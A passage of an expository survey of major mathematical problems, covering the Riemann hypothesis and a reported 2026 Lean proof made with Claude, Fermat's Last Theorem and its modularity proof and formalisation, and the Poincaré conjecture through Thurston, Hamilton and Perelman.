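Whole numbers also have no useful derivative. Suppose an operation *D* obeys the usual sum and product rules for derivatives. Then *D*(1) = *D*(1·1) = *D*(1) + *D*(1), so *D*(1) = 0. Every whole number comes from adding or subtracting 1s, so *D* is zero for all of them.

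The whole numbers also lack a counterpart to Weil's surface. Polynomials in *x* and polynomials in *y* share a field of constants, so one can combine them into polynomials in two independent variables. The whole numbers contain no field of constants, and combining two copies of them in the same way gives only the whole numbers again.

For decades mathematicians looked for substitutes, such as geometry over an imagined "field with one element". Another approach used trace formulas, identities that relate zeros to primes. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a survey from February 2026, outlines a strategy of this kind. Its calculation uses only the primes below 13 and approximates the first 50 zeros, with errors ranging from about 10⁻⁵⁵ to 10⁻³. The approximations provably lie on the line, but to prove the hypothesis this way, mathematicians would still have to show that they converge to the true zeros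 as more primes are included.

Weil compared the relationship between whole numbers, function fields and geometry to an inscription in three languages, with parts missing. The number theorist Hector Pasten used a similar image in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He said that a proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

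### Alpöge's account of the new proof

Levent Alpöge found his proof of 20 November with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it only as a Lean program of about 17 million lines, with a four-page note on his website. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for the functions that control primes in sequences such as 1, 11, 21, 31, ...

Passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* describe the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. Alpöge writes that he began by combining two ideas in a toy setting, where one of them made a famous earlier result "very simple". He probably means the theorems of Weil and Deligne. He then looked for an analogue over the whole numbers, where he could not differentiate and so needed a replacement for multiplicity.

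The replacement was a chain of theta lifts. A theta function is an infinite sum with many hidden symmetries, such as 1 + 2*t* + 2*t*⁴ + 2*t*⁹ + …, where the exponents are squares. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another. According to Alpöge, each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity, and Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, such as ψ(*X*). Stepanov's order of vanishing was also about the square root of the number of elements.

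The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Claude had already made some progress on the zeta function in August, when Anthropic reported a partial result from a request to resolve the hypothesis. The note is one participant's account and depends partly on a summary Claude wrote. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he warned his description of them "might make zero sense".

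Other people's reading of the code supports the general outline. According to an analysis by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, summarised in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. This resembles Stepanov's argument, because a nonzero whole number divisible by *M* is at least *M* in size, just as a nonzero polynomial divisible by (*x* − *b*)^ℓ has degree at least ℓ. But only Alpöge's own account supports the claim that the toy setting led him to the proof.

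### Checking the proof

A Lean proof can mislead if the formal statement differs from the intended one, if the code contains an unproved assumption, or if the checking program has a bug. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. That statement is short enough for people to read and compare with Riemann's.

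In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports the checks he finished on 21 November. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran every file through Lean's kernel, a small checking program, and then used nanoda, an independently written kernel, to check the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Neither kernel found an error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The Lean community's certification, also issued on 21 November, covered both the statement and the proof.

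On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers had removed only about 8 per cent of the original by deleting unused code. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it and repackaged it. He also replaced some parts with new arguments. Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted the 76,000-line version and that its five theorems were identical to the originals.

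These checks make an error in the proof very unlikely, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication and a two-year wait. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo and his former adviser Brian Conrad had planned to spend about another year on it. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that within about eight hours Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof. Vakil took no position on whether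 the strategy was sound.

The draft is also incomplete. On page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros. HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 Anthropic專家稱憑AI破解 史丹福學者另拋證明* reports that Conrad considers Masullo's approach credible, but ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu* describes experts as fairly sceptical. Until Masullo repairs the gaps, the manuscript is a proposed strategy rather than a second proof.

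### Explaining the proof

Nobody had published a complete account of Alpöge's proof for human readers by early December. His note mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he said on 23 November that this figure was a joke, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. According to ITHome, the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the original Lean code, and much of the rest develops established theories that Mathlib lacked.

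Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The guide then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. These gaps do not affect the Lean proof, but they mean a mathematician can't yet follow the whole argument from the guide. The guide does work through the simplest case in full, which concerns the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve whose arc length leads to elliptic curves closely related to *y*² = *x*³ + *x*. Root.cz also mentions AI-assisted expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which nobody has fully reviewed.

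Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or a new connection found. The newsletter Understanding AI judged in late November that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it met this expectation. Alpöge's account, if correct, describes a new connection between Stepanov's multiplicity and theta lifts.

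Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians can already use the fact that it is true. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) takes a large class of functions similar to ζ(*s*) and limits how many of their zeros can lie far to the right of the line. An earlier result gave this limit for real parts above 9/10. The new paper extends it to real parts above 3/4 by assuming the Lindelöf hypothesis, a bound on the growth of ζ(*s*) that follows from the Riemann hypothesis. The argument does not use any steps from Alpöge's proof.

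The method may also be useful elsewhere. Root.cz reports that on 29 November Axiom Math announced it had extended the argument to the zeta functions of two large families of number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the Lean code compiles, but the code relies on three additional axioms that stand for published theorems. Someone still has to verify that each axiom matches the theorem it represents.

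## Fermat's Last Theorem before and after the modularity conjecture

Fermat's Last Theorem states that the equation

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in the 1630s and claimed to have a proof, which nobody has ever found. The theorem is as sharply posed as the Riemann hypothesis, but for most of its history nothing else in mathematics seemed to depend on it. Corry (2007), in *On the History of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, argues that it stayed at the edge of number theory for some 350 years and that few mathematicians worked on it seriously.

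In 1816 a friend suggested that Gauss compete for a French prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kleiner (2000) recounts in *From Fermat to Wiles* that Gauss replied that the theorem "as an isolated proposition has very little interest for me", because he could easily write down many similar statements that nobody could prove or refute. He expected a broader theory of complex whole numbers to yield the theorem as one of its less interesting corollaries. Sophie Germain, the first person with a strategy for all exponents, sent him her ideas in 1819, but he did not answer. Hilbert left the theorem off his list, although he praised it in his lecture for leading Ernst Kummer to ideal numbers.

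### Kummer's ideal numbers

It is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4 and for odd primes, because a solution for exponent 15, for example, is also a solution for exponent 5 (*a*¹⁵ is the fifth power of *a*³). By 1840 mathematicians had dealt only with exponents 3, 4, 5 and 7. In March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had a proof for every exponent. For an odd prime *p*, he used a complex number ω, other than 1, whose *p*th power is 1, and wrote

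*a*^*p* + *b*^*p* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + ω*b*)(*a* + ω²*b*)…(*a* + ω^(*p* − 1)*b*).

The product is *c*^*p*. Lamé reasoned that if no two of the factors have a common divisor, each factor must itself be a *p*th power. He hoped to use this to construct an endless sequence of ever smaller solutions, which is impossible for positive whole numbers.

Joseph Liouville objected at the same meeting. Lamé's step is valid for ordinary whole numbers because they factor into primes in only one way, but nobody present could show that the same is true of numbers built from ω. The step does fail in some number systems. Among the numbers *m* + *n*√−5, with *m* and *n* whole, we have

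9 = 3 · 3 = (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5),

and none of these factors splits any further. So 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 have no common divisor except 1 and −1, and their product is a square. Yet neither is a square or minus a square, because the square of *m* + *n*√−5 contains 2*mn*√−5, and 2*mn* is even.

In May Liouville read out a letter from Kummer, who had shown in a paper of 1844 that unique factorisation also fails for numbers built from ω. The first failure is at *p* = 23. Kummer restored unique factorisation by introducing what he called ideal numbers. In the example with √−5, two of them are

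α = (1 + √−5)/√2 and β = (1 − √−5)/√2.

The numbers α and β do not belong to the original system, but 3 = αβ, 2 + √−5 = −β² and 2 − √−5 = −α². Both factorisations of 9, 3 × 3 and (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5), therefore consist of two αs and two βs.

In this example 2 + √−5 is, apart from the sign, the square of an ideal number but not of an actual one. To repair Lamé's proof, Kummer had to show that a factor equal to the *p*th power of an ideal number is also the *p*th power of an actual number. He could do this whenever *p* does not divide the class number, a whole number that measures how badly unique factorisation fails. (For √−5 the class number is 2, which is why the argument fails for squares.) Kummer's argument proved the theorem for every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67, which he treated separately.

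Richard Dedekind later developed ideal numbers into the modern theory of ideals, which is the basis for the study of number fields. But Hilbert's account of how the theory began is probably too simple. Historians such as Harold Edwards have argued that Kummer cared more about reciprocity laws than about Fermat's problem. These laws describe when one number is a square, cube or higher power modulo another. Ideal numbers had an early and impressive use in Fermat's problem, but Kummer might well have found them without it.

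### The Wolfskehl prize

In June 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks from the will of Paul Wolfskehl for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kleiner puts its value at about $1 million in today's money. According to its notice, *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), the Academy would consider only printed work and would wait at least two years after publication so that mathematicians could comment, as the Clay Institute does now.

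These rules deterred few people. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports 621 incorrect proofs in the first year alone, and MacTutor mentions thousands in total. A large reward for a problem that anyone can understand mostly attracted people who did not see why it was hard. The ideas that eventually led to a proof came from research unrelated to the prize.

The money was useful in other ways. *Poincaré-Week in Göttingen, in Light of the Hilbert-Poincaré Correspondence of 1908–1909* (Walter, 2018) describes how Hilbert used 2,500 marks from the Wolfskehl foundation to bring Henri Poincaré to Göttingen for six lectures, which led to a productive exchange about radio waves. The prize also kept the theorem famous. A book extract in *Wolfskehl Prize* credits the prize's story with drawing Andrew Wiles to the problem when he was ten. Wiles received the prize in 1997, when inflation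 had reduced its value to about $50,000.

### Elliptic curves and modular forms

In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama proposed the conjecture that finally connected Fermat's theorem to the rest of number theory, and Goro Shimura and André Weil later made it more precise. According to the conjecture, every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form, a highly symmetric function.

Take the elliptic curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*², and count its solutions modulo a prime *p*. Modulo 2, all four combinations of *x* and *y* work. Now multiply out the infinite product

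*t*(1 − *t*)²(1 − *t*¹¹)²(1 − *t*²)²(1 − *t*²²)²(1 − *t*³)²(1 − *t*³³)²… = *t* − 2*t*² − *t*³ + 2*t*⁴ + *t*⁵ + 2*t*⁶ − 2*t*⁷ − …

| Prime *p* | Solutions modulo *p* | *p* minus the number of solutions | Coefficient of *t*^*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns agree for every prime. If we write *t* = e^(2π*iz*), the product becomes a function *f* of a complex number *z* that satisfies

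*f*((*kz* + *l*)/(*mz* + *n*)) = (*mz* + *n*)² *f*(*z*)

for all whole numbers *k*, *l*, *m* and *n* such that *kn* − *lm* = 1 and *m* is a multiple of 11. The number 11 is the level of the form. The modular forms in the conjecture obey this equation for some level, and must also vanish at certain boundary points. An elliptic curve is modular if its point counts match the coefficients of such a form, as they do here. The level depends on the primes modulo which the curve becomes singular, meaning that it crosses itself or has a sharp point.

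### From a counterexample to a form of level 2

In 1985 Gerhard Frey described what a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would mean for this conjecture. Suppose that *a*^*p* + *b*^*p* = *c*^*p* for some prime *p* of at least 5, where *a*, *b* and *c* have no common factor. Frey considered the elliptic curve

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*^*p*)(*x* + *b*^*p*).

The right-hand side is zero at 0, *a*^*p* and −*b*^*p*. The distances between these three points are *a*^*p*, *b*^*p* and *a*^*p* + *b*^*p*, which is *c*^*p*. Apart from a power of 2, the curve's discriminant is the product of the squares of these distances, (*abc*)^(2*p*). It would be very unusual for every odd prime in a discriminant to have an exponent divisible by *p*, and Frey suspected that such a curve could not be modular.

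If Frey's curve were modular, the level of its form would be the product of the distinct primes dividing *abc* (after a suitable choice of order and signs for *a*, *b* and *c*). Jean-Pierre Serre formulated precisely what was needed to get a contradiction from this, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. Ribet's theorem lets one remove an odd prime from the level if its exponent in the discriminant is a multiple of *p*. The new form matches the curve's point counts only modulo *p*, but that is enough for the contradiction. An earlier result of Barry Mazur shows that Frey's curve also meets the theorem's technical condition.

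If Frey's curve were modular, every odd prime could be removed from its level, which would leave a form of level 2. There are no forms of level 2, because the number of independent forms of a given level equals the genus of a certain surface, and for level 2 this surface is a sphere, which has genus 0. (The form in the table has the lowest level possible, 11.) Frey's curve therefore cannot be modular, so a proof that all curves of its kind are modular would also prove Fermat's theorem.

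This made the problem more important before anyone had solved it. A counterexample would now have refuted a conjecture that shaped much of mathematicians' thinking about elliptic curves, whereas before it would have contradicted little else they believed. Wiles said that Ribet had tied the theorem to a problem "that would never go away", and that his own childhood dream had become respectable to work on. Kleiner thinks Gauss misjudged the theorem, but it was still an isolated statement in 1816, when Gauss objected to it for that reason.

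### What Wiles and Taylor proved

Wiles worked on the modularity conjecture for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in June 1993. His colleague Nicholas Katz then found a gap that Wiles could not fix at first. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor repaired it in September 1994, and their two papers, 129 pages in all, appeared in 1995. The papers prove that every semistable elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular. In a semistable curve, at most two of the three roots of the cubic are equal modulo any prime (the definition is slightly different for the prime 2). Frey's curve is semistable, so Fermat's theorem follows.

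Wiles used Galois representations to compare elliptic curves with modular forms. An elliptic curve has nine points *P* with 3*P* = 0, including the point at infinity. The coordinates of the other eight are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. Any symmetry that rearranges such roots while respecting addition and multiplication also rearranges the nine points, and a 2 × 2 matrix of numbers modulo 3 describes this rearrangement. For almost all primes *p*, these matrices determine the number in the third column of the table, *p* minus the number of solutions, modulo 3. The points with 9*P* = 0, 27*P* = 0 and so on determine the same number modulo 9, 27 and higher powers of 3. Modular forms also have matrices of this kind, so to prove that a curve is modular, it is enough to show that its matrices come from a modular form.

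Wiles began with the matrices modulo 3. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell shows that these come from a modular form, provided they satisfy a condition called irreducibility. The theorem's proof depends on the group of such matrices being small and having an uncomplicated structure. This structure is closely related to why the general equation of the fourth degree can be solved by a formula with roots.

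Wiles then had to get from 3 to all higher powers of 3, a step now known as modularity lifting. Many extensions of the matrices modulo 3 satisfy the conditions that an elliptic curve's matrices must satisfy. One algebraic object, *R*, describes all these extensions, and another, *T*, describes those that come from modular forms. He proved that *R* = *T*, so every permitted extension comes from a modular form, including the one that belongs to the curve. The gap in his 1993 proof was in an estimate of the size of *R*. Taylor and Wiles closed it by adding carefully chosen primes to the level, which made *R* and *T* grow in a way they could control.

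This leaves curves whose matrices modulo 3 are reducible. For these Wiles used the prime 5, although no theorem like Langlands and Tunnell's was available for it. For each such curve, he found a second one with the same matrices modulo 5 but suitable matrices modulo 3. The second curve is modular by the argument for 3, so the shared matrices modulo 5 come from a modular form. Modularity lifting with powers of 5 then shows that the original curve is modular. This covers every remaining case because no semistable curve has reducible matrices modulo both 3 and 5.

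### Modularity after Fermat

Number theorists consider Fermat's theorem settled, but the methods of Wiles and Taylor have become standard tools, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem Doesn’t Need to Be Enhanced* (2019). In 1999 four mathematicians, including Taylor, extended the proof of modularity to all elliptic curves over the rationals. By 2011 modularity lifting had also led to a proof of the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the numbers in the third column of the table are distributed as *p* varies.

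In *Modularity theorems for abelian surfaces*, Boxer, Calegari and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to abelian surfaces, the two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. They had already shown that every abelian surface over the rationals becomes modular over some larger number field, but they could prove modularity over the rationals themselves only for a vanishing share of surfaces. Many abelian surfaces come from curves *y*² = *f*(*x*) where *f* has degree 5 or 6, and the new theorem covers 11,743 of the 66,158 such curves in a standard database, about 18 per cent. The team expects the theorem to apply to a positive share of all abelian surfaces, however one counts them.

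The proof uses a switch between 2 and 3, modelled on Wiles's switch between 3 and 5. For a surface *A*, it finds another surface *B* with the same matrices modulo 3, and with matrices modulo 2 to which known theorems apply. Lifting from 2 shows that *B* is modular, and lifting from 3 then shows that *A* is. Unlike in Wiles's case, lifting at first produces only a *p*-adic modular form, a kind of limit of modular forms that may not be a modular form itself. The hardest part of the paper is proving that, under certain conditions, the limit is a modular form.

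### The proof in Lean

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a project to write a proof of Fermat's theorem in Lean, with funding until September 2029. Anthropic's Claude finished first, between 7 and 17 August 2026. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The proof closely follows the original argument, whereas Buzzard's team is using a more modern version. Buzzard wrote in *FLT*, on his blog Xena, that Fermat's theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 that Freek Wiedijk had proposed as challenges for proof-checking software.

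Soon afterwards, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean allowed it to accept a very short, false proof of the same theorem. Anthropic's proof is unlikely to depend on such a bug, since the independent checker nanoda also accepted it. Buzzard compiled the code himself and inspected about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs. He thought it extremely unlikely that the agents had cheated, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

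Buzzard had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9 per cent, and he wrote that the Lean version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was much more impressed that AI agents could formalise thousands of pages of research in eleven days. But the code can't enter Mathlib in its present form, because the library does not accept reviews by AI and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code. Buzzard's project will continue to submit the underlying number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide for people to explore the modern proof.

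## The Poincaré conjecture and Thurston's geometrisation programme

The Poincaré conjecture states that the three-dimensional sphere is the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point. Henri Poincaré raised it as a question in 1904, too late for Hilbert's list, but it is one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Like Fermat's Last Theorem, it was known to follow from a much larger conjecture before anyone proved it.

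The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Poincaré Conjecture* explains the idea with surfaces. A rubber band around an apple can shrink to a point without leaving the surface. A band that passes through the hole of a doughnut cannot shrink to a point unless the band or the doughnut breaks. Poincaré knew that the sphere is the only closed surface (finite in extent and without an edge) on which every band can shrink to a point.

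Gluing two discs together along their rims makes an ordinary sphere. Similarly, gluing every point on the surface of one solid ball to the matching point on the surface of another makes a three-dimensional sphere. A traveller who leaves one ball enters the other, so the space is finite but has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point. If each face of a cube is glued to the opposite face instead, a straight line between two opposite faces becomes a loop that cannot shrink to a point. According to the conjecture, any closed three-dimensional space without such loops is a three-dimensional sphere, however distorted it looks.

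### Poincaré's first version

In 1900 Poincaré made the stronger claim that a closed space with the same homology as a sphere must be a sphere. This turned out to be false, as Milnor (2003) recounts in *Towards the Poincaré Conjecture and the Classification of 3-Manifolds*. Homology ignores the order in which a path follows different loops. For example, a path might follow a loop *a*, then a loop *b*, then *a* backwards and then *b* backwards. In homology, this path counts as zero because *a* and *b* each cancel their reverse. But it may be impossible to shrink the path to a point, since *b* comes between *a* and its reverse. The fundamental group, which Poincaré developed, keeps track of the order. It consists of all loops from a fixed point, where two loops count as the same if one can slide into the other.

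By 1904 Poincaré had used the fundamental group to find a counterexample. Each point of his space represents a position of a regular dodecahedron turning about its centre, and positions that look alike count as one point. A loop is therefore a movement after which the dodecahedron looks the same as before. There are 120 kinds of loop, and only one kind can shrink to a point. But all of them are combinations of paths like the one above, so homology cannot distinguish this space from a sphere.

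Poincaré then asked whether a closed space in which every loop can be shrunk to a point must be a sphere. Thurston (1982), in *Three Dimensional Manifolds, Kleinian Groups and Hyperbolic Geometry*, points out that Poincaré posed this as a question rather than a conjecture, and did not pursue it because it would have taken him too far from his subject.

### Higher dimensions

The question extends to spaces of any dimension, but from dimension four onwards, higher-dimensional spheres inside the space must be able to shrink as well as loops. Stephen Smale proved the conjecture for dimensions five and up in papers of 1960 and 1961, and John Stallings, Christopher Zeeman and Andrew Wallace published arguments for some or all of these dimensions at about the same time. Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional case in 1982, leaving only the original three-dimensional case open.

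Higher dimensions are easier because they offer more room. Two roads that cross on flat ground meet, but a bridge can take one over the other. In a space of dimension *n*, two two-dimensional sheets typically meet in a set of dimension 4 − *n*, which means curves in three dimensions and isolated points in four. In five or more dimensions, a small push separates them.

Smale builds the space from standard blocks called handles, then cancels unnecessary handles in pairs until only two balls glued along their surfaces remain. Two handles cancel if two particular spheres cross exactly once. After some rearrangement, any extra crossings come in pairs of opposite direction. Smale removes each pair by stretching a disc between the two crossings and pushing one of the spheres across it. This works only if the disc does not cross itself, which a small adjustment ensures when at least five dimensions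 are available.

In four dimensions the disc may cross itself at isolated points. Freedman removed these crossings with an infinite construction, but the resulting discs may be crinkled rather than smooth. In three dimensions a disc may cross itself along whole curves. Max Dehn, who had solved Hilbert's third problem, claimed in 1910 that if such a disc has no crossings near its edge, one can replace it with a disc that does not cross itself. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument 19 years later, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos finally proved the claim in 1957. Smale's method still did not work in three dimensions, because the curves to be separated lie on a surface, and the disc used to push them apart would have to lie within that surface too. The proofs for higher dimensions depend on room that three dimensions lack, so solving the generalisation first did not solve the original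 problem.

One version of the four-dimensional problem is still open. Freedman proved that one can match the points of the space with those of the sphere continuously, but the smooth Poincaré conjecture is that one can also do this smoothly, without creases. In three dimensions the two versions are equivalent. Milnor discovered in 1956 that the smooth version is false in seven dimensions. *From knots to four-manifolds* (2026) notes that in every dimension except four, mathematicians have reduced counting the smooth versions of the sphere to a problem in algebraic topology. In *A novel construction of homotopy 4-spheres and real projective 4-spaces*, Torres (2026) greatly enlarged the set of possible counterexamples but did not confirm any of them. Spektrum's *Das letzte Rätsel der Poincaré-Vermutung* described the smooth problem as unsolved in August 2026, and nobody appears to have announced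 a solution since.

### Thurston's conjecture

Every closed surface can carry a uniform geometry. On a sphere, the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°. A doughnut surface can be flat, with angles that add up to exactly 180°, and surfaces with more holes can have hyperbolic geometry, where they add up to less. William Thurston wrote that until recently there had been little reason to expect anything similar in three dimensions. He conjectured that one can cut every closed three-dimensional space in a standard way into pieces that each carry one of eight uniform geometries.

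The cutting has two stages. The first is to cut along spheres and fill the resulting holes with balls, which Kneser proved in 1929 ends after finitely many steps. The second is to cut along certain doughnut-shaped surfaces. Three of the eight geometries are spherical, flat and hyperbolic. Two combine a sphere or a hyperbolic plane with a straight line, and the other three are more twisted.

Gluing together the opposite faces of a solid dodecahedron can produce a space with spherical or hyperbolic geometry, depending on how far each face is turned first. A tenth of a full turn gives Poincaré's counterexample. Three edges of the dodecahedron then meet at each edge of the new space, so the angle between adjacent faces must be 120°. That angle is only about 116.6° in flat space, but it is larger in spherical geometry, where a dodecahedron of the right size fits exactly. With three tenths of a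 turn, five edges meet and the angle must be 72°, which is possible in hyperbolic geometry. Herbert Seifert and Constantin Weber described this hyperbolic space in 1933.

Thurston's conjecture implies Poincaré's. In spherical geometry, 120 copies of the dodecahedron fill the three-dimensional sphere, and each copy represents the whole of Poincaré's counterexample. Every closed space with spherical geometry comes from dividing the sphere into copies in this way, and the number of copies equals the number of kinds of loop in the space. If every loop can shrink to a point, there is only one copy, so the space is the sphere itself. Closed spaces with any of the other seven geometries contain loops that cannot shrink to a point.

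### Evidence for the larger claim

Thurston hoped that his conjecture would be "a more productive guide to research" than Poincaré's question because it applies to all three-dimensional spaces. To test Poincaré's conjecture, one needs a space in which every loop can be shrunk to a point. If the conjecture is true, every such space is topologically a sphere, so mathematicians learn little about other spaces from a successful test. Thurston's conjecture predicts a geometry for any space one can describe, and finding that geometry helps mathematicians understand the space.

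The first tests came from knots. In the 1970s Robert Riley used a computer to find hyperbolic geometries on the spaces around certain knots in the three-dimensional sphere. This encouraged Thurston to prove that the space around a knot is hyperbolic unless the knot can be drawn on an ordinary doughnut surface or runs inside a tube around another knot.

One can also remove a tube around a knot and glue it back differently, which is called Dehn surgery. Thurston proved that if the space around the knot is hyperbolic, all but finitely many ways of gluing the tube back give a hyperbolic space. Every closed three-dimensional space in which a right hand cannot become a left hand can be made from the sphere by Dehn surgery on one or more knots, which may be linked. Thurston wrote a computer program that looked for hyperbolic geometries on one family of these spaces. He learned from its results which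 ones were hyperbolic, then proved by hand that the rest had other geometries.

Thurston also proved the geometrisation conjecture for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds. A closed Haken manifold contains a surface, other than a sphere, on which any loop that cannot shrink to a point within the surface cannot do so in the surrounding space either. One can cut along such surfaces repeatedly until only balls remain, which allows a proof by induction. Thurston thought that having such a surface had little to do with whether a space is hyperbolic, so the theorem was good evidence for the conjecture in general, and it was reasonable to expect it to hold for other spaces too. But the theorem provided no method for the spaces Poincaré had asked about, because closed Haken manifolds always contain loops that cannot shrink to a point, so none of them could have been a counterexample to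 his conjecture.

The partial results were already useful. A closed space can carry at most one hyperbolic geometry, so its volume in that geometry helps to tell it apart from other spaces. Thurston's theorem was also an essential part of the proof of the Smith conjecture. The conjecture concerns smooth, orientation-preserving symmetries of the three-dimensional sphere that return every point to its place after finitely many repetitions. It states that if such a symmetry fixes some points but not all, the fixed points form an unknotted circle.

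### The 24 questions

Thurston's article also contained a list of 24 questions, beginning with the geometrisation conjecture. Many of the others concern hyperbolic spaces and their symmetries. Three are requests for computer programs, for example to find hyperbolic geometries, and mathematicians responded by writing SnapPea and other software.

By 2012 mathematicians had resolved 22 of Thurston's 24 questions. Question 19, which is to describe hyperbolic spaces that come from number theory, remained open. Like Hilbert's twenty-third problem, it is too open-ended to have a definite solution. The other open question, number 23, is the precise problem of proving that the volumes of hyperbolic spaces are not all rational multiples of one another.

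This is a much better record than Hilbert's list has, but Thurston's questions all came from one subject in which he had already proved major theorems. An answer to one could help with others. The sixteenth question is, roughly, whether every space in a large class has a finite cover that is a Haken manifold. A finite cover is a larger space that wraps around the original a whole number of times. Ian Agol proved in 2012 that the answer is yes, building on work by Daniel Wise. His proof starts from a hyperbolic geometry on the space, and for many of these spaces we know that one exists only from the answer to the first question.

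### Hamilton's Ricci flow

In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a way to find uniform geometries by letting a space change shape. One chooses any way of measuring lengths, called a metric *g*, and lets it change according to

∂*g*/∂*t* = −2 Ric,

where the Ricci curvature, Ric, describes the average curvature in each direction. Distances shrink in directions of positive curvature and grow in directions of negative curvature. A round three-dimensional sphere with initial radius *r*₀, for example, has radius *r* at time *t*, where

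*r*² = *r*₀² − 4*t*.

If *r*₀ is 1, the sphere shrinks to a point at time 1/4.

The flow tends to even out curvature, much as heat spreads from hot places to cold ones. Hamilton proved that if the Ricci curvature is positive everywhere at the start, the space becomes rounder as it shrinks. If every loop in the space can also be shrunk to a point, the space must therefore be a sphere. But nobody knew how to find a metric with positive Ricci curvature on an arbitrary space with this loop property.

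With other metrics, the flow can run into singularities, places where the curvature becomes infinite. The total curvature *R* at a point, called the scalar curvature, changes according to

∂*R*/∂*t* = Δ*R* + 2|Ric|².

The term Δ*R* spreads curvature out, but the second term, a sum of squares, keeps increasing it. Suppose two large round regions are joined by a thin neck. A cross-section of the neck is a small two-dimensional sphere, which is strongly curved, so the neck can pinch off while the regions at its ends are still large. Hamilton proposed cutting the neck just before this happens, closing the two holes with caps and letting the flow continue. This required every singularity in three dimensions to have a manageable shape, which he could not prove.

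### Perelman's three preprints

Grigori Perelman posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003 that overcame these difficulties. In *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, from November 2002, he found quantities that never decrease under the flow. The simplest is

*F* = ∫(*R* + |∇*f*|²)*e*^(−*f*) d*V*,

where *f* is an auxiliary function that changes along with the metric. If *f* changes in the right way, then

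d*F*/d*t* = 2∫|Ric + ∇²*f*|²*e*^(−*f*) d*V*.

The right-hand side is the integral of a square with a positive weight, so it cannot be negative.

To control collapse, Perelman used a related quantity, *W*, which also depends on the scale at which one looks at the space. He proved that, up to any finite time, there is a positive constant *κ* such that any ball of small radius *r* with curvature no greater than about 1/*r*² has volume at least *κr*³. A much smaller volume would make *W* extremely low. Since *W* never decreases, it would have had to be at least as low at the start, which it was not.

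This excluded a singularity that had worried Hamilton. Its shape is an endless tube with one closed end, multiplied by a straight line. Far along the tube, this space is almost flat but very thin in one direction. The volume of a large ball of radius *r* there grows like *r*² rather than *r*³, which violates Perelman's bound.

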